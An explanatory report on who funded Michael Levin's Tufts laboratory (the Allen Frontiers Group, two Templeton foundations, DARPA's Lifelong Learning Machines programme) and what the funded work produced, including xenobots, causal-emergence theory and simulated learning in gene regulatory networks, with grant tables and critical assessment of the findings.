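# Templeton and DARPA funding for Michael Levin's research at Tufts: diverse intelligence and xenobots

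## Who has funded Michael Levin's work at Tufts, and how much did they give?

Michael Levin is a developmental and synthetic biologist at Tufts University. He studies how groups of cells build a correctly shaped body and repair it after damage, and he argues that in doing this they remember, learn and pursue goals without a brain. Outside biology he is best known for xenobots, small moving organisms that he and his collaborators made from frog cells. He moved his laboratory to Tufts in 2009 and now directs the Allen Discovery Center there. The main funders of this research are the Microsoft co-founder Paul G. Allen, two charities in the Templeton family of foundations, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense.

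### The founding grant

The largest known sum came from Paul G. Allen. On 23 March 2016, the Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group (2016), which he founded that year to fund research at the edges of bioscience, announced $10 million over four years for a new center under Levin, the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University for Reading and Writing the Morphogenetic Code. Tufts Now reported in *Tufts Receives $10 Million to Study Life Sciences* (2016) that Allen made only two such grants in the country, and that the other went to Stanford University.

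Only the initial $10 million is firm, and it is less clear how much more might have followed. The Frontiers Group spoke of a potential $20 million over eight years. Tufts University's *A $10 Million Investment in the Life Sciences*, written for alumni, gives a figure of up to $30 million over the same period. The two figures agree if the $20 million was to come on top of the first $10 million, though the Frontiers Group's wording reads more naturally as a total. The initial $10 million supported a team that included over a dozen people in Levin's laboratory and about nine more at Harvard, Princeton and elsewhere, with engineers and computer scientists working alongside biologists.

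### What the lab studies

Morphogenesis, the source of "morphogenetic" in the center's title, is the process by which cells build a body or organ of a particular shape. An embryo goes through it once, and a salamander repeats part of it to regrow a lost leg. The salamander's cells stop growing when the leg is complete. Genes supply the list of parts, but Levin thinks the list does not explain how millions of cells settle on one large-scale shape or detect that they have reached it. His laboratory looks for the answer in bioelectricity. Many kinds of cell, not only nerve cells, change their voltage and pass electrical signals to their neighbours. The "code" is the relation Levin expects to find between these electrical patterns and the resulting anatomy. Researchers would read the code by measuring a pattern to predict the shape, and write it by altering the pattern so that the cells build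 something else.

Levin also thinks, more contestably, that if a tissue stores a target shape, registers damage and acts to correct it, biologists should describe it with concepts from behavioural science, such as memory, learning and goals. Basal cognition means sensing, memory, learning and decision-making in living systems without a nervous system, or in the evolutionary precursors of nervous systems. Diverse intelligence is the wider study of problem-solving and learning in any system, including animals, cells, collectives and machines. The Levin Lab counts tissues, organs, robots and AI software among the intelligences it hopes to detect and communicate with.

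Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Establishing Communication and Control aimed at Multiple, Nested Intelligences Within an Organism*, the public summary of one of Levin's grants, defines intelligence as the capacity of a complex system to change its activity flexibly toward particular goal states. The word "flexibly" matters because a thermostat also has a goal state but only one way of reaching it. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a regenerating limb could satisfy it without feeling or understanding anything.

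A xenobot is a self-moving cluster of cells, under a millimetre wide, made from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. Levin's team introduced xenobots in 2020. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Communicating with Unconventional Intelligences*, the embryonic skin cells in them form new body shapes and behave little like a frog. Xenobots have no brain or nerve cells. They interest Levin because natural selection never shaped their body for any task, so any goals they appear to pursue need another explanation.

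### Two charities and a defence agency

In this report, "Templeton" refers to two legally separate funders. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) supports research on diverse intelligences. The John Templeton Foundation (JTF), the larger US foundation, has an endowment of about $3.9 billion and gives around $140 million a year. It paid for Levin's work on purpose in living things. The two foundations also made separate grants to a Stanford project on the boundaries of humanity. JTF's *Grant Database* lists $2,888,272 for the project in 2021. TWCF later gave it $99,997, which its award page, *The Boundaries of Humanity*, describes as a supplement to the JTF grant.

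JTF and TWCF are legally and financially separate, but the subjects they fund overlap. In 2024, JTF gave Indiana University $2,184,907 to develop a research community in diverse intelligences, which is also a TWCF theme. Santa Fe Institute's *New Awards* lists $246,689 from TWCF, through Indiana University, for a project in the same field. A combined "Templeton" total for Levin is therefore reasonable, as long as it is clear that the grants came from two organisations.

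DARPA sets a programme's goals first and then selects teams to pursue them, whereas the John Templeton Foundation (JTF) invites researchers to send in their own project ideas (*Grant Calendar*, 2019). Levin's group joined DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a programme announced in 2017 to build AI systems that keep learning in use without forgetting what they learned before. DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) lists Tufts among the chosen teams. Payment could depend on results. Georgia Tech (2018) reported that its own L2M team would receive up to $2 million if it completed its milestones.

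### The awards

TWCF has published pages for at least five grants to Levin. The earliest, *The Evolution of "Read-Write" Information in Biology*, dealt with how living tissue acquires information that is not in its genes. *Novel Theory, Software, and Biological Strategies for Targeting Multiple Levels* followed in 2018 and dealt with explaining anatomy above the level of molecules. By far the largest grant, *Re-training Molecular Networks*, came after the grants on nested intelligences and xenobots. It dealt with whether gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes that turn one another up or down through their products, can learn. JTF's database lists one more award. Tufts University's *Major Grants & Fellowship and Grant Institutions* confirms the amounts of the two largest Templeton grants and lists the JTF project's term as three years.

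| Funder | Number | Title | Dates | Sum | Funder's category or programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWCF | 0140 | The Evolution of "Read-Write" Information in Biology | Jan 2016 – Aug 2017 | $368,513 | Big Questions |
| Allen Frontiers Group | – | Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University | Announced March 2016; four years | $10,000,000 | Allen Discovery Centers |
| DARPA | – | Tufts team in L2M | Team named May 2018 | Not found | Lifelong Learning Machines |
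| TWCF | 0273 | Novel Theory, Software, and Biological Strategies for Targeting Multiple Levels of Biological Organization | Sept 2018 – Aug 2020 | $233,896 | Big Questions |
| TWCF | 0315 | Establishing Communication and Control aimed at Multiple, Nested Intelligences Within an Organism In Vivo | April 2019 – March 2022 | $233,855 | Big Questions |
| TWCF | 0552 | Communicating with Unconventional Intelligences | Feb 2021 – Feb 2022 | $234,000 | Big Questions |
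| JTF | 62212 | Synthetic Living Machines and the Emergence of Purpose | 2021; three years | $2,133,060 | Life Sciences |
| TWCF | 0606 | Re-training Molecular Networks | April 2022 – March 2026 | $3,922,051 | Genetics and Genius |

The four TWCF grants that began in 2018 or later total $4,623,802, or $6,756,862 with the JTF award. Including Grant 0140 raises the TWCF total to $4,992,315 and the combined Templeton total to $7,125,375. These totals are minimums because JTF may have made awards to Levin before about 2019, and either foundation's money can reach a laboratory through another university, as it did at Santa Fe.

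The Templeton total is about 71% of Allen's $10 million. Allen committed $2.5 million a year for four years, while the Templeton awards span more than ten years and average about $0.7 million a year. The Templeton awards were also very uneven. Grant 0606 alone makes up 79% of everything TWCF is known to have given Levin (85% excluding grant 0140). It overlapped with the JTF project for at least most of two years, when the two together were worth about $1.7 million a year.

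TWCF's first grant to Levin began in January 2016, almost three months before Allen's announcement, so Templeton was funding him before the center existed. By the time his team introduced xenobots in 2020, TWCF had awarded him a modest $836,264 under the grants listed here. The two large awards, which account for 85% of the known Templeton total, both came later, so only Templeton's small early grants could have supported the invention of xenobots.

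Three of those TWCF grants are almost the same size, at $233,896, $233,855 and $234,000, probably because of an administrative threshold. JTF's 2019 calendar defines small grants as requests for $234,800 or less, a limit that its charter established and that JTF adjusts from time to time for inflation. The University of Palermo's *John Templeton Foundation*, a notice to its researchers, lists the same figure for the August 2021 deadline. Dozens of JTF's own awards are for $234,800 or just below, including one of $234,799 to the Colorado School of Mines. From 2023 the awards cluster around $260,000 instead, as one would expect after an adjustment for inflation.

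Levin's three grants were each between $800 and $945 below JTF's old threshold for small requests, but they came from TWCF. TWCF may have used the same threshold, or applicants who knew the JTF rule may have budgeted to fit it. No TWCF statement of a ceiling has come to light, and Grant 0140 is evidence against a strict cap, because TWCF filed it under "Big Questions" like the other three and it exceeded the threshold by over $130,000. The threshold was not a maximum at JTF either. The foundation used it to separate small requests from large ones, which it sometimes reviewed at different times of the year.

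The DARPA row has no sum because no published figure for the Tufts award could be found. DARPA's announcement gives no amount for any team, though the federal government's spending database may well include the Tufts award. Georgia Tech's team in the same programme could receive up to $2 million. That gives a sense of scale for a university team but is not an estimate for Tufts, whose team had a different task and may have had different terms. If the Tufts award was close to $2 million, DARPA gave about as much as JTF and well above what TWCF had given by 2020. Without the actual figure, the funders behind the xenobots can't be ranked exactly.

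The US Office of Naval Research, like DARPA, was a military sponsor. In the 2021–22 financial year it gave $708,848 to Levin and the Tufts engineer Fiorenzo Omenetto for a one-year project on high-resolution imaging of living skin, about three times as much as any of the small TWCF grants. The Guy Foundation gave the laboratory $199,589 for research on bioelectric fields. The Sloan Foundation supported Levin and Philip Kurian, a physicist at Howard University, in a study of agency in a slime mould that can reassemble itself after being broken into pieces.

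### The position in 2026

TWCF funded Levin's work continuously for more than seven and a half years. Grant 0315 overlapped with the one before it, and grant 0606 began on 1 April 2022, the day after 0315 ended. The last of these grants was scheduled to end on 31 March 2026. It is unclear whether TWCF then extended the project, made a new award or stopped its funding.

The other dated commitments in the table had run out earlier. Allen's first four years ended in 2020, and even the eight-year term that the Frontiers Group said was possible would have ended in 2024. A three-year JTF project awarded in 2021 would have finished by about 2025, unless JTF extended it, and JTF's list of awards from roughly 2019 to 2026 includes no second award under Levin's name. These end dates do not show that the laboratory is short of money, because universities often obtain extensions, sub-awards from partner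 institutions do not appear under the recipient's name, and private donors need not announce their gifts. The acknowledgements in the laboratory's 2026 papers would be the best guide to its current funders, but the names listed there have not yet been established.

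## How did a DARPA machine-learning programme come to pay for robots made of frog cells?

DARPA started Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) because AI systems stop learning once they are put to use. Developers fix a neural network's settings after training, so it keeps making the same mistake in situations that its training did not cover. In its 2017 announcement, DARPA contrasted this with human drivers, who get better at handling unfamiliar situations as they gain experience.

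Training the network only on the new situation tends to damage its performance on old tasks, because it stores all its skills in one shared set of connection strengths, which the training changes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy, according to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019), was to take the system offline and retrain it on a dataset that included the new information.

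Hava Siegelmann, the programme's manager, listed five core capabilities of an L2M system in her July 2018 slides, *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*. The system should keep learning while in use, apply old skills to new tasks without forgetting them, choose what to perceive based on its mission, balance stability against change (including knowing when to learn), and remain safe while its behaviour changes. One of her examples was a car that gets better on snowy roads each time it drives on them.

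L2M had two technical areas. Teams in the first built complete learning systems and their components. Teams in the second studied how organisms learn and tried to translate the mechanisms into computation, so biologists could take part in a machine-learning programme. When DARPA named the teams, it did not assign Tufts to either area, but the Tufts project fits the second.

### What DARPA expected from Tufts

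In May 2018 DARPA described the Tufts project as a study of regeneration in animals like salamanders, aimed at creating flexible robots that could alter their structure and function as their environment changed. Two months later, Siegelmann's slides put Levin's name beside "somatic computation", meaning computation by the body's tissues rather than by a brain. She linked it to bioelectricity, recovery from injury, flexible robots and adaptation to new environments. Neither description mentioned robots made of living cells.

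Regeneration is a less obvious model for machine learning than what some other L2M teams studied. The team at the University of California, Irvine, for example, studied how two parts of the brain, the hippocampus and the cortex, share the work of memory. The case for regeneration rests partly on animals that keep their memories while their bodies change drastically. *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* (Kriegman, Walker and colleagues, 2019) cites flatworms that regrow their heads and still remember what they learned before decapitation, and butterflies that remember things from their time as caterpillars, although the caterpillar's brain almost completely dissolves during metamorphosis. An AI system with a comparable ability could change a great deal without losing what it had learned.

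A robot might also adapt by changing its body instead of its control program. Sam Kriegman, then a doctoral student of the roboticist Josh Bongard at the University of Vermont, made this argument in his thesis, *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine* (2020). The same sequence of motor commands produces different behaviour in a body of a different shape, so a robot could keep learning through changes to its body without overwriting its controller.

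### From silicone to frog cells

The 2019 paper tested part of this idea. The researchers simulated a four-legged robot made of 140 soft cubes that could each swell or shrink. To find controllers that made it walk, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best designs and copies them with random changes. They then damaged the simulated robot in nine ways, from cutting off half a leg to removing three quarters of its body. In one set of trials the algorithm could change only the controller, and in the other only the resting shape of the remaining cubes.

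Changing the robot's shape was often better than changing its controller, and never worse. When the robot lost all four legs, the algorithm repeatedly produced bodies with new legs, although the researchers had rewarded only distance travelled. These robots moved faster than the undamaged original.

The team had much less success with a physical version made of inflatable silicone rubber. It reproduced the new shapes only roughly and did not walk. The experiment involved only one task, so it did not test whether a robot could learn a second skill and keep the first.

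The shape-changing robot closely matches what DARPA had described in 2018. In Scientific American's video about the project, *These Researchers Used AI to Design a Completely New 'Animal Robot'*, Kriegman recalled that the original idea was to bring computer scientists and developmental biologists together to create adaptable AI systems and robots. "There was nothing about building robots out of frog cells," he said.

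The change came from Douglas Blackiston, a developmental biologist in Levin's group who had earlier made tadpoles with working eyes on their tails. After watching the simulations, he thought he could build the virtual creatures from frog cells. Kriegman was doubtful and, by his own account, may have brushed him off. Blackiston built a first version anyway, within about two weeks of raising the idea, according to the biomedical engineering society IEEE EMBS. The team took about another year to show that the living versions behaved as the simulations predicted.

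Levin's account makes the origin sound more deliberate. He told the biotechnology magazine Grow by Ginkgo that he wanted to build a synthetic system from the bottom up and use it to study how cells cooperate. He also mentioned many conversations with Bongard about biology, robotics and AI. The two accounts are compatible if Levin was describing a long-standing interest and Kriegman was describing the plan for the funded project.

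Accounts also differ on when the collaboration started. Blackiston puts it around 2017, while the Vermont newspaper Seven Days gives the summer of 2018. Both could be right if the researchers started planning when DARPA announced L2M and began the funded work after it chose their team the following year.

### How the team designed and built the first xenobots

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues introduced xenobots in January 2020 in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*. Their method started with two simulated building blocks, passive cubes that represented skin and contracting cubes that represented heart muscle. An evolutionary algorithm assembled the cubes into random bodies, scored each body by how far it moved in ten seconds, and kept and altered the best. The researchers ran the algorithm 100 times from different random starts and took the best design from each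 run.

Two filters then reduced the number of designs. A builder cannot control exactly when each heart cell contracts, so the robustness filter randomly altered the timing of the contractions and ranked the designs by how well they still moved. The build filter removed designs that were impractical to make or hard to extend later. Hollows had to be at least 100 micrometres wide, about 12% of the body's length, because living tissue closes smaller gaps. Muscle could make up at most 50% of the body, which saved energy and left room for other kinds of cell, such as sensors.

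Blackiston built the chosen designs by hand. He placed tissue that would become heart muscle between two layers of future skin from frog embryos and let them heal together for an hour. Later he carved the result with fine forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick. Bongard estimated that each xenobot took about four hours.

The researchers used early failures to correct the simulation. In the first round, the simulated creatures ran on dry land with precisely timed muscles, and they evolved bounding gaits that kept them off the ground 47% of the time. Real xenobots never left the bottom of the dish. For the second round, the researchers simulated water and drag and randomized the timing of the contractions. The new designs touched the ground 93.3% of the time.

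For the main test, the team built six copies of one design and recorded them in 27 ten-minute runs. The xenobots moved in the direction the simulation had predicted (P < 0.01, meaning a match this good would occur by chance alone less than once in a hundred times). The researchers then turned the same six upside down for another 22 runs. The inverted xenobots travelled significantly less far (P < 0.0001), and the simulated design also did worse when inverted (P < 0.001).

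The comparison is good evidence that the movement depended on the body's shape and muscle placement, since the cells were the same in both positions. However, it covers only one design, and all 49 runs came from six bodies. The algorithm also designed bodies to remove chosen objects and to carry an object in a pouch, but the team showed these working only in simulation. Real xenobots did gather loose debris into piles, though nobody had designed them to do so.

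### Swimming and self-replication

*A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues, 2021) introduced xenobots that swam using cilia, the tiny beating hairs that normally grow on a tadpole's skin, instead of heart muscle. They could heal after damage, and groups of them behaved collectively. The researchers also added a protein that recorded exposure to a particular wavelength of light. They described it as a writable molecular memory, though recording exposure is much less than learning.

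Later that year, in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) put 12 swimming xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. The xenobots pushed some of the cells together into piles, and over five days the larger piles developed into new swimming xenobots. None formed in dishes without parent xenobots. Spherical parents produced one generation of offspring in four of five trials and two in the fifth.

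An evolutionary algorithm then searched for better parent shapes, and the team built one that resembled a C. In three trials, C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations, though a fungal infection cut the first trial short. Blackiston later spoke of "four or five" generations to IEEE EMBS and "five to six" in the Scientific American video, but the paper reports no more than four.

The xenobots also needed a lot of help to replicate. For each round, the researchers chose the 12 largest offspring, moved them to a new dish and supplied fresh cells. The C-shaped parents produced spheres, so their offspring did not inherit the improved design.

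### Who paid for the xenobot papers

The researchers acknowledged the same DARPA agreement, HR0011-18-2-0022, for the silicone robot, the first xenobots and the self-replication study, so the move from silicone to living cells took place within one award. In the 2020 paper, Kriegman and colleagues identified the agreement as part of L2M.

| Paper | DARPA | National Science Foundation (NSF) | Others acknowledged |
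|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-changing robot, 2019 | L2M agreement | Soft-robotics award 1830870 | NASA, for one author |
| First xenobots, January 2020 | L2M agreement | Soft-robotics award 1830870 and cell-systems award 0939511 | Allen Frontiers Group |
| Swimming xenobots, March 2021 | Not established | Award 2020247 | Not established |
| Self-replication, November 2021 | L2M agreement | None | Allen Frontiers Group, University of Vermont, Tufts |

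The NSF, a US government agency that funds basic research, also contributed substantially to the early work. Its soft-robotics award supported both the silicone robot and the first xenobots, so DARPA was not the only funder whose robotics money went to frog cells. *New Knowledge*, Brown's 2020 account in the University of Vermont's magazine, credited DARPA and the NSF but not Allen.

Neither Templeton foundation appears in the acknowledgements of the papers on the silicone robot, the first xenobots or self-replication. It is less certain whether either appears in the paper on the swimming xenobots, because the NSF's public repository lists only the NSF's own award for that paper.

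It is not yet clear whether L2M was the laboratory's only DARPA funding. Another possible source is Bioelectronics for Tissue Regeneration, a programme DARPA set up to speed wound healing. Its subject is much closer to Levin's main research than machine learning is, but no award to him under it has been confirmed.

### Is a xenobot only an animal cap?

Some developmental biologists object that a xenobot is neither new nor a robot. The animal cap, a region of the early frog embryo, normally becomes skin and nerve tissue. Biologists have known for decades that if they cut it out, it rounds up into a ball of skin, grows cilia and swims. The critics see "xenobot" as just a new name for this tissue. Blackiston told Seven Days that the work had "enraged" some of his colleagues, partly because of words such as "biobot".

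*Biological Robots* (2023) is an essay in which Blackiston, Kriegman, Bongard and Levin each gave their own view. Blackiston conceded much of the criticism. He agreed that the simplest swimming xenobots are animal caps and that their movement was not a discovery. He avoids the word "xenobot" and prefers "biomachine". But he replied that other designs go beyond the animal cap, including bodies with heart muscle at chosen locations and shapes that tissue would not form unaided. He also argued that a robot can be made of any material, as long as people design it, it runs autonomously and it does work they specify.

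This reply is strongest for the walking xenobots of 2020. The team had suppressed their cilia, so the cilia-driven swimming already known in animal caps cannot explain how they moved. The reply is weaker for the spherical swimmers, although the discovery that they could build copies of themselves from loose cells was new, even if the preparation was not.

Whether any of them count as robots depends partly on how much useful work the definition requires. In the same essay, Kriegman wrote that xenobots "cannot solve any problems at all" yet and have no known way of using sensation to guide their movement. Brown's magazine article had described them as able to move toward a target.

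The four authors also disagree about what the cells are doing. Levin describes a xenobot as a "proto-organism" that frog skin cells form by default when signals from the rest of the embryo no longer direct them. Blackiston, who built all the living designs, does not consider xenobots organisms. He wrote that the data do not support press reports of cognition or of cells spontaneously generating new functions.

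### What came back to machine learning

L2M's second technical area was meant to apply lessons from biology to computing. The xenobot work mainly did the reverse, using AI to design xenobots, which did not themselves learn. One general lesson for engineers from the 2020 paper was that a well-chosen body shape can turn the randomly timed contractions of many parts into steady movement. That could help people design soft robots, but it does not prevent neural networks from forgetting.

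Bongard's laboratory worked on forgetting more directly. *A Good Body Is All You Need* (2021), by Powers, Grindle and colleagues, describes a search for robot designs that avoid catastrophic interference, the problem behind catastrophic forgetting. It kept the idea that a suitable body can make learning easier, but used no living cells. It is unclear whether L2M paid for this paper, and no L2M publication has been identified that turns a finding from xenobots into a learning algorithm.

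By late 2021 L2M had a new manager, Ted Senator, and was concentrating on practical systems. DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021) contains the agenda and slides of an October workshop on the programme's second phase. It covers a simulated drone that learned to avoid new obstacles, software for driving in changing conditions and an agent for the computer game StarCraft II. No one from Tufts spoke. The University of Vermont's speaker, Nick Cheney, discussed an artificial version of neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that regulates activity and learning in the brain.

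The systems that DARPA was preparing for use drew mainly on brains and neural networks, and none of the talks on the workshop agenda dealt with regeneration. However, the agenda was not a full list of the teams that DARPA was funding, and the self-replication paper acknowledged the Tufts agreement the following month.

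## What did the Templeton grants pay for, and what did the projects find?

The later Templeton projects are based on the idea that researchers can predict and control living matter better if they treat cells, tissues and gene networks as things that learn and pursue goals. The projects led to theory, computer models and a guide to testing for learning, but the promised experiments on living tissue are much harder to find.

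### Can a coarser description have more causal power?

In its summary of grant 0273, the Templeton World Charity Foundation argues that biologists have produced plenty of molecular data but few theories that explain anatomy, because they often assume that the most detailed model of an organism is the best one. Levin's team proposed to address this with causal emergence, a theory introduced by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* defines causal emergence as occurring when grouping a system's detailed states into coarser ones reveals stronger causal effects.

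Hoel's measure is called effective information. An experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and calculates how much the chosen state reveals about the next one. The result is in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose a cell has four molecular states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from state 4 it always stays in 4. If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state. No uncertainty remains if we know the cell started in state 4, but three possibilities, or 1.58 bits, remain if we know it started in any one of the others. The average remaining uncertainty is (3 × 1.58 + 0) / 4 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

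If we group states 1 to 3 as "growing" and call state 4 "stopped", a growing cell always keeps growing and a stopped cell always stays stopped, so the present state determines the next one. This coarser description has 1 bit of effective information, more than the original description, because grouping the states removes only noise.

However, grouping also changes how often the experimenter picks each state. The experimenter picks "stopped" half the time in the coarse description, but picks state 4 only a quarter of the time in the detailed one. If the experimenter picked state 4 half the time, the detailed description would also score exactly 1 bit, and the coarse one would lose its advantage. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) partly addresses this concern by reporting instances of causal emergence under every measure of causation it assessed, and with several ways of choosing the states.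 *Engineering Emergence* (2025) calculates how much each level contributes instead of searching for a single best level, so a system can be "top-heavy" or "bottom-heavy".

It is unclear what grant 0273 produced, since TWCF's summary lists no publications. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes one study of the kind the grant was meant to support. Klein and colleagues analysed protein interactions in more than 1,800 species and found less noise in the coarser networks. Nothing yet links that study to the grant, and its findings on protein interactions are far from explaining the shape of a limb.

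### Ants, embryonic tissue and xenobots

The plans for grant 0315 were more concrete. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the researchers would train an ant colony as a single learner, shaping the behaviour of the whole colony rather than that of individual ants. They would also make trainable tissues from embryonic cells and produce an "intelligence detector kit", a set of simple protocols for users from high school upwards.

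No known publication reports a trained colony, a trained embryonic tissue or a finished kit. TWCF appears to list only one output, *Minimal Developmental Computation*, which simulates how cells form a pattern. In the model, a cell's activity could eventually depend more on the internal controller of a distant cell than on its own. The paper speculates that gene therapy for cancer might therefore work better on the healthy cells around a tumour. The simulation is relevant to how tissues coordinate, but it doesn't show that they can be taught.

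In Grant 0552, which concerned xenobots, the Templeton World Charity Foundation asked how a group of cells could come to have memories and goals that belong to the group and not to any one cell, and whether researchers could communicate with such a group. The listed output, Abramson and Levin's *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* (2021), is a guide for bioengineers to testing an unfamiliar organism for learning without knowing what is inside it. Abramson and Levin recommended testing first for simple changes, such as a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, before trying to reward particular actions. For example, an experimenter could reward a xenobot on every fifth trip along a runway, since it is unlikely to press a lever.

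This guide comes closest to the promised detector kit, although it is written for professional scientists. It contains no training results for xenobots and calls their learning capacity "as yet unknown".

A later experiment found that xenobots respond to sound. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, compared gene activity in spherical xenobots and in frog embryos of the same age. After they excluded genes typical of skin, which xenobots would express anyway, at least 537 gene transcripts were still more abundant in the xenobots. Some were related to the perception of sound and vibration. The researchers then put xenobots on a loudspeaker and played a 300-hertz tone for ten minutes. The xenobots changed how they moved, and the embryos did not. An experimenter could use sound as a signal in training, but the response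 itself is not memory. It has not been established whether either Templeton foundation supported the study.

### How a gene network could learn

Grant 0606 is based on a claim, reported by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, that standard models of gene regulatory networks (GRNs) show at least six forms of learning. The foundation says the discovery could reshape medicine "if verified in the lab".

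The idea comes from Pavlov's dogs. Food made them salivate and a bell did not, but after Pavlov had paired the two often enough, the bell alone made them salivate. A simplified network of four genes can do something similar. Gene U corresponds to the food, gene C to the bell and gene R to the salivation. Gene M switches on only when U and C are active together, and then keeps itself on. R is active whenever U is active, or whenever C and M are active together.

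| Step | U | C | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stimulate U | On | Off | Off | On |
| Before training, stimulate C | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Training, stimulate both | On | On | On | On |
| Rest | Off | Off | On | Off |
| Test, stimulate C | Off | On | On | On |

After training, C controls R, which it did not affect before. The only lasting change is that M is now on. The network's wiring and genes are the same as before.

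In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (2022), Biswas, Clawson and Levin looked for such effects in 35 published models of gene, protein and metabolic networks. These models use equations in which activity rises and falls continuously instead of switching on and off. The researchers tried every assignment of three components to the roles of U, C and R. They kept the combinations in which U changed R but C did not, and then simulated the training. They tested for five kinds of memory and separately looked for two simpler changes in response.

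| Type | Training | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|
| UCS-based memory | Stimulate U | R stays changed after the stimulus ends |
| Pairing memory | Stimulate U and C together | R stays changed, but only if both were stimulated |
| Transfer memory | Stimulate U alone | C can now change R |
| Associative memory | Stimulate U and C together | C can now change R |
| Consolidation memory | Stimulate U and C together | C can change R after a further delay |
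| Habituation | Stimulate U repeatedly | R responds less |
| Sensitization | Stimulate U repeatedly | R responds more |

This makes seven types, and none is the operant conditioning that TWCF mentions, in which a system's own actions determine what happens to it next. TWCF does not list its six types. Its claim probably refers to an earlier paper on simpler, on-off networks, which Levin wrote with Hoel, Surama Biswas and Santosh Manicka. The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers* page dates that paper to 2021. Abramson and Levin's guide has a table of six types of learning, including operant conditioning, but it lists them as types to test for.

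### How strong is the evidence from the models?

Of the 35 models, 31 had some kind of memory, and three of the four exceptions had fewer than four components. Biswas and colleagues write in the paper's discussion that all the models had memory, which contradicts their results. They also built 500 random networks with a similar size and pattern of connections. Most types of memory were rarer in these networks, and random changes to the connections destroyed them more easily. This is the paper's best evidence that evolution has something to do with the effect, and that it is not simply a property of any network with feedback loops.

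The biological networks had no advantage in other tests. When the researchers trained two associative memories one after the other, every network, biological or random, lost both. The researchers called this catastrophic forgetting, the same problem that DARPA's L2M programme aimed to solve in AI. When they trained the two memories at the same time, about half of the random networks kept both, compared with only two of the biological ones.

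The standard training stimulus was also strong, at 100 times a component's normal level. Stimuli of 10 and 50 times the normal level usually worked about as well, but even a tenfold change could be hard to produce safely in a patient. Adding random noise increased memory by 20% on average.

The clearest potential medical use is for drugs that stop working. The researchers treated this as habituation and found it in all 27 models that they could test. In 17 of the 27, briefly stimulating a different component restored the response in at least some cases. Sensitization, which they used to represent side effects that grow with each dose, could be undone in only 8 of 27 models. Associative memory suggests another use, in which a doctor could pair a toxic drug with a harmless one until the harmless one produces the benefit alone. The first claim in a January 2022 Tufts patent application, which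 lists Levin and Biswas as inventors, begins with giving a patient a therapeutic agent together with an inert one.

Later work extended the simulations. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, describes a way to find stimuli that erase a chosen memory without changing the network's connections. In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) connected this work to the theory behind grant 0273. They found that a model network scores higher on a measure of causal emergence after conditioning, so training seems to make the network act more as a whole.

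### What has reached living cells?

All of these learning results come from computers. Grant 0606 was also supposed to produce biological experiments, plus a device and software for finding training protocols for any type of cell. No published experiment has been identified in which living cells showed associative conditioning through their gene networks, and no such device has appeared. Results may still come, because laboratory work often takes years to publish.

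A convincing experiment would need to rule out simpler explanations. For example, cells might respond to the harmless drug after training only because the toxic drug had made them sensitive to everything. Abramson and Levin's guide describes a control that would help, in which researchers use two neutral stimuli, pair only one with the effective stimulus, and check whether the response increases only for the paired one.

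The outputs TWCF lists for the grant are about groups of cells instead. One discusses collective intelligence in general. In the other, *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (2024), Shreesha and Levin use a simulation to study how cells that each look after their own position could still build a correct body. "Stress" here means the error a cell registers when it is in the wrong place. Levin had already suggested in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that stress signals bind parts into a larger whole by making one part's problem unpleasant for its neighbours.

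The simulated embryo was a grid of two kinds of cell in scrambled order, and the target was a picture of a smiling face. Misplaced cells tried to move to where they were needed, but cells already in the right place blocked their way. In one version, a blocked cell could pass its stress to neighboring cells, which then opened a path for it. The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to improve populations of embryos, and the populations that shared stress reached the face faster than those that did not. An observer who saw only the pattern of stress could not tell what the cells were building.

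The speed advantage is partly built into the model, because its rules leave a surrounded cell stuck for good without sharing. The model does show that selfish cells can cooperate in this way, since each one acts only to lower its own stress. That leaves open whether real embryos do the same, and Shreesha and Levin say the molecules involved are largely unknown.

### Will a frog-salamander chimera grow legs?

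The John Templeton Foundation (JTF) project proposed the most direct test of whether talk of goals is useful. In its project summary, the foundation asks whether an animal made from both frog and salamander embryo cells will grow legs. Young axolotls, the salamanders that Levin's laboratory uses, have legs, but young tadpoles do not. According to the summary, no existing model predicts the outcome, and the project would test whether a "purpose-driven approach" predicts and controls such outcomes better.

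The project is Levin's, though that summary doesn't name an investigator. Elsewhere the John Templeton Foundation names him as leader of its project on synthetic living machines and purpose. *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry*, which combines simulations with frog experiments, lists both JTF grant 62212 and TWCF grant 0606 as his.

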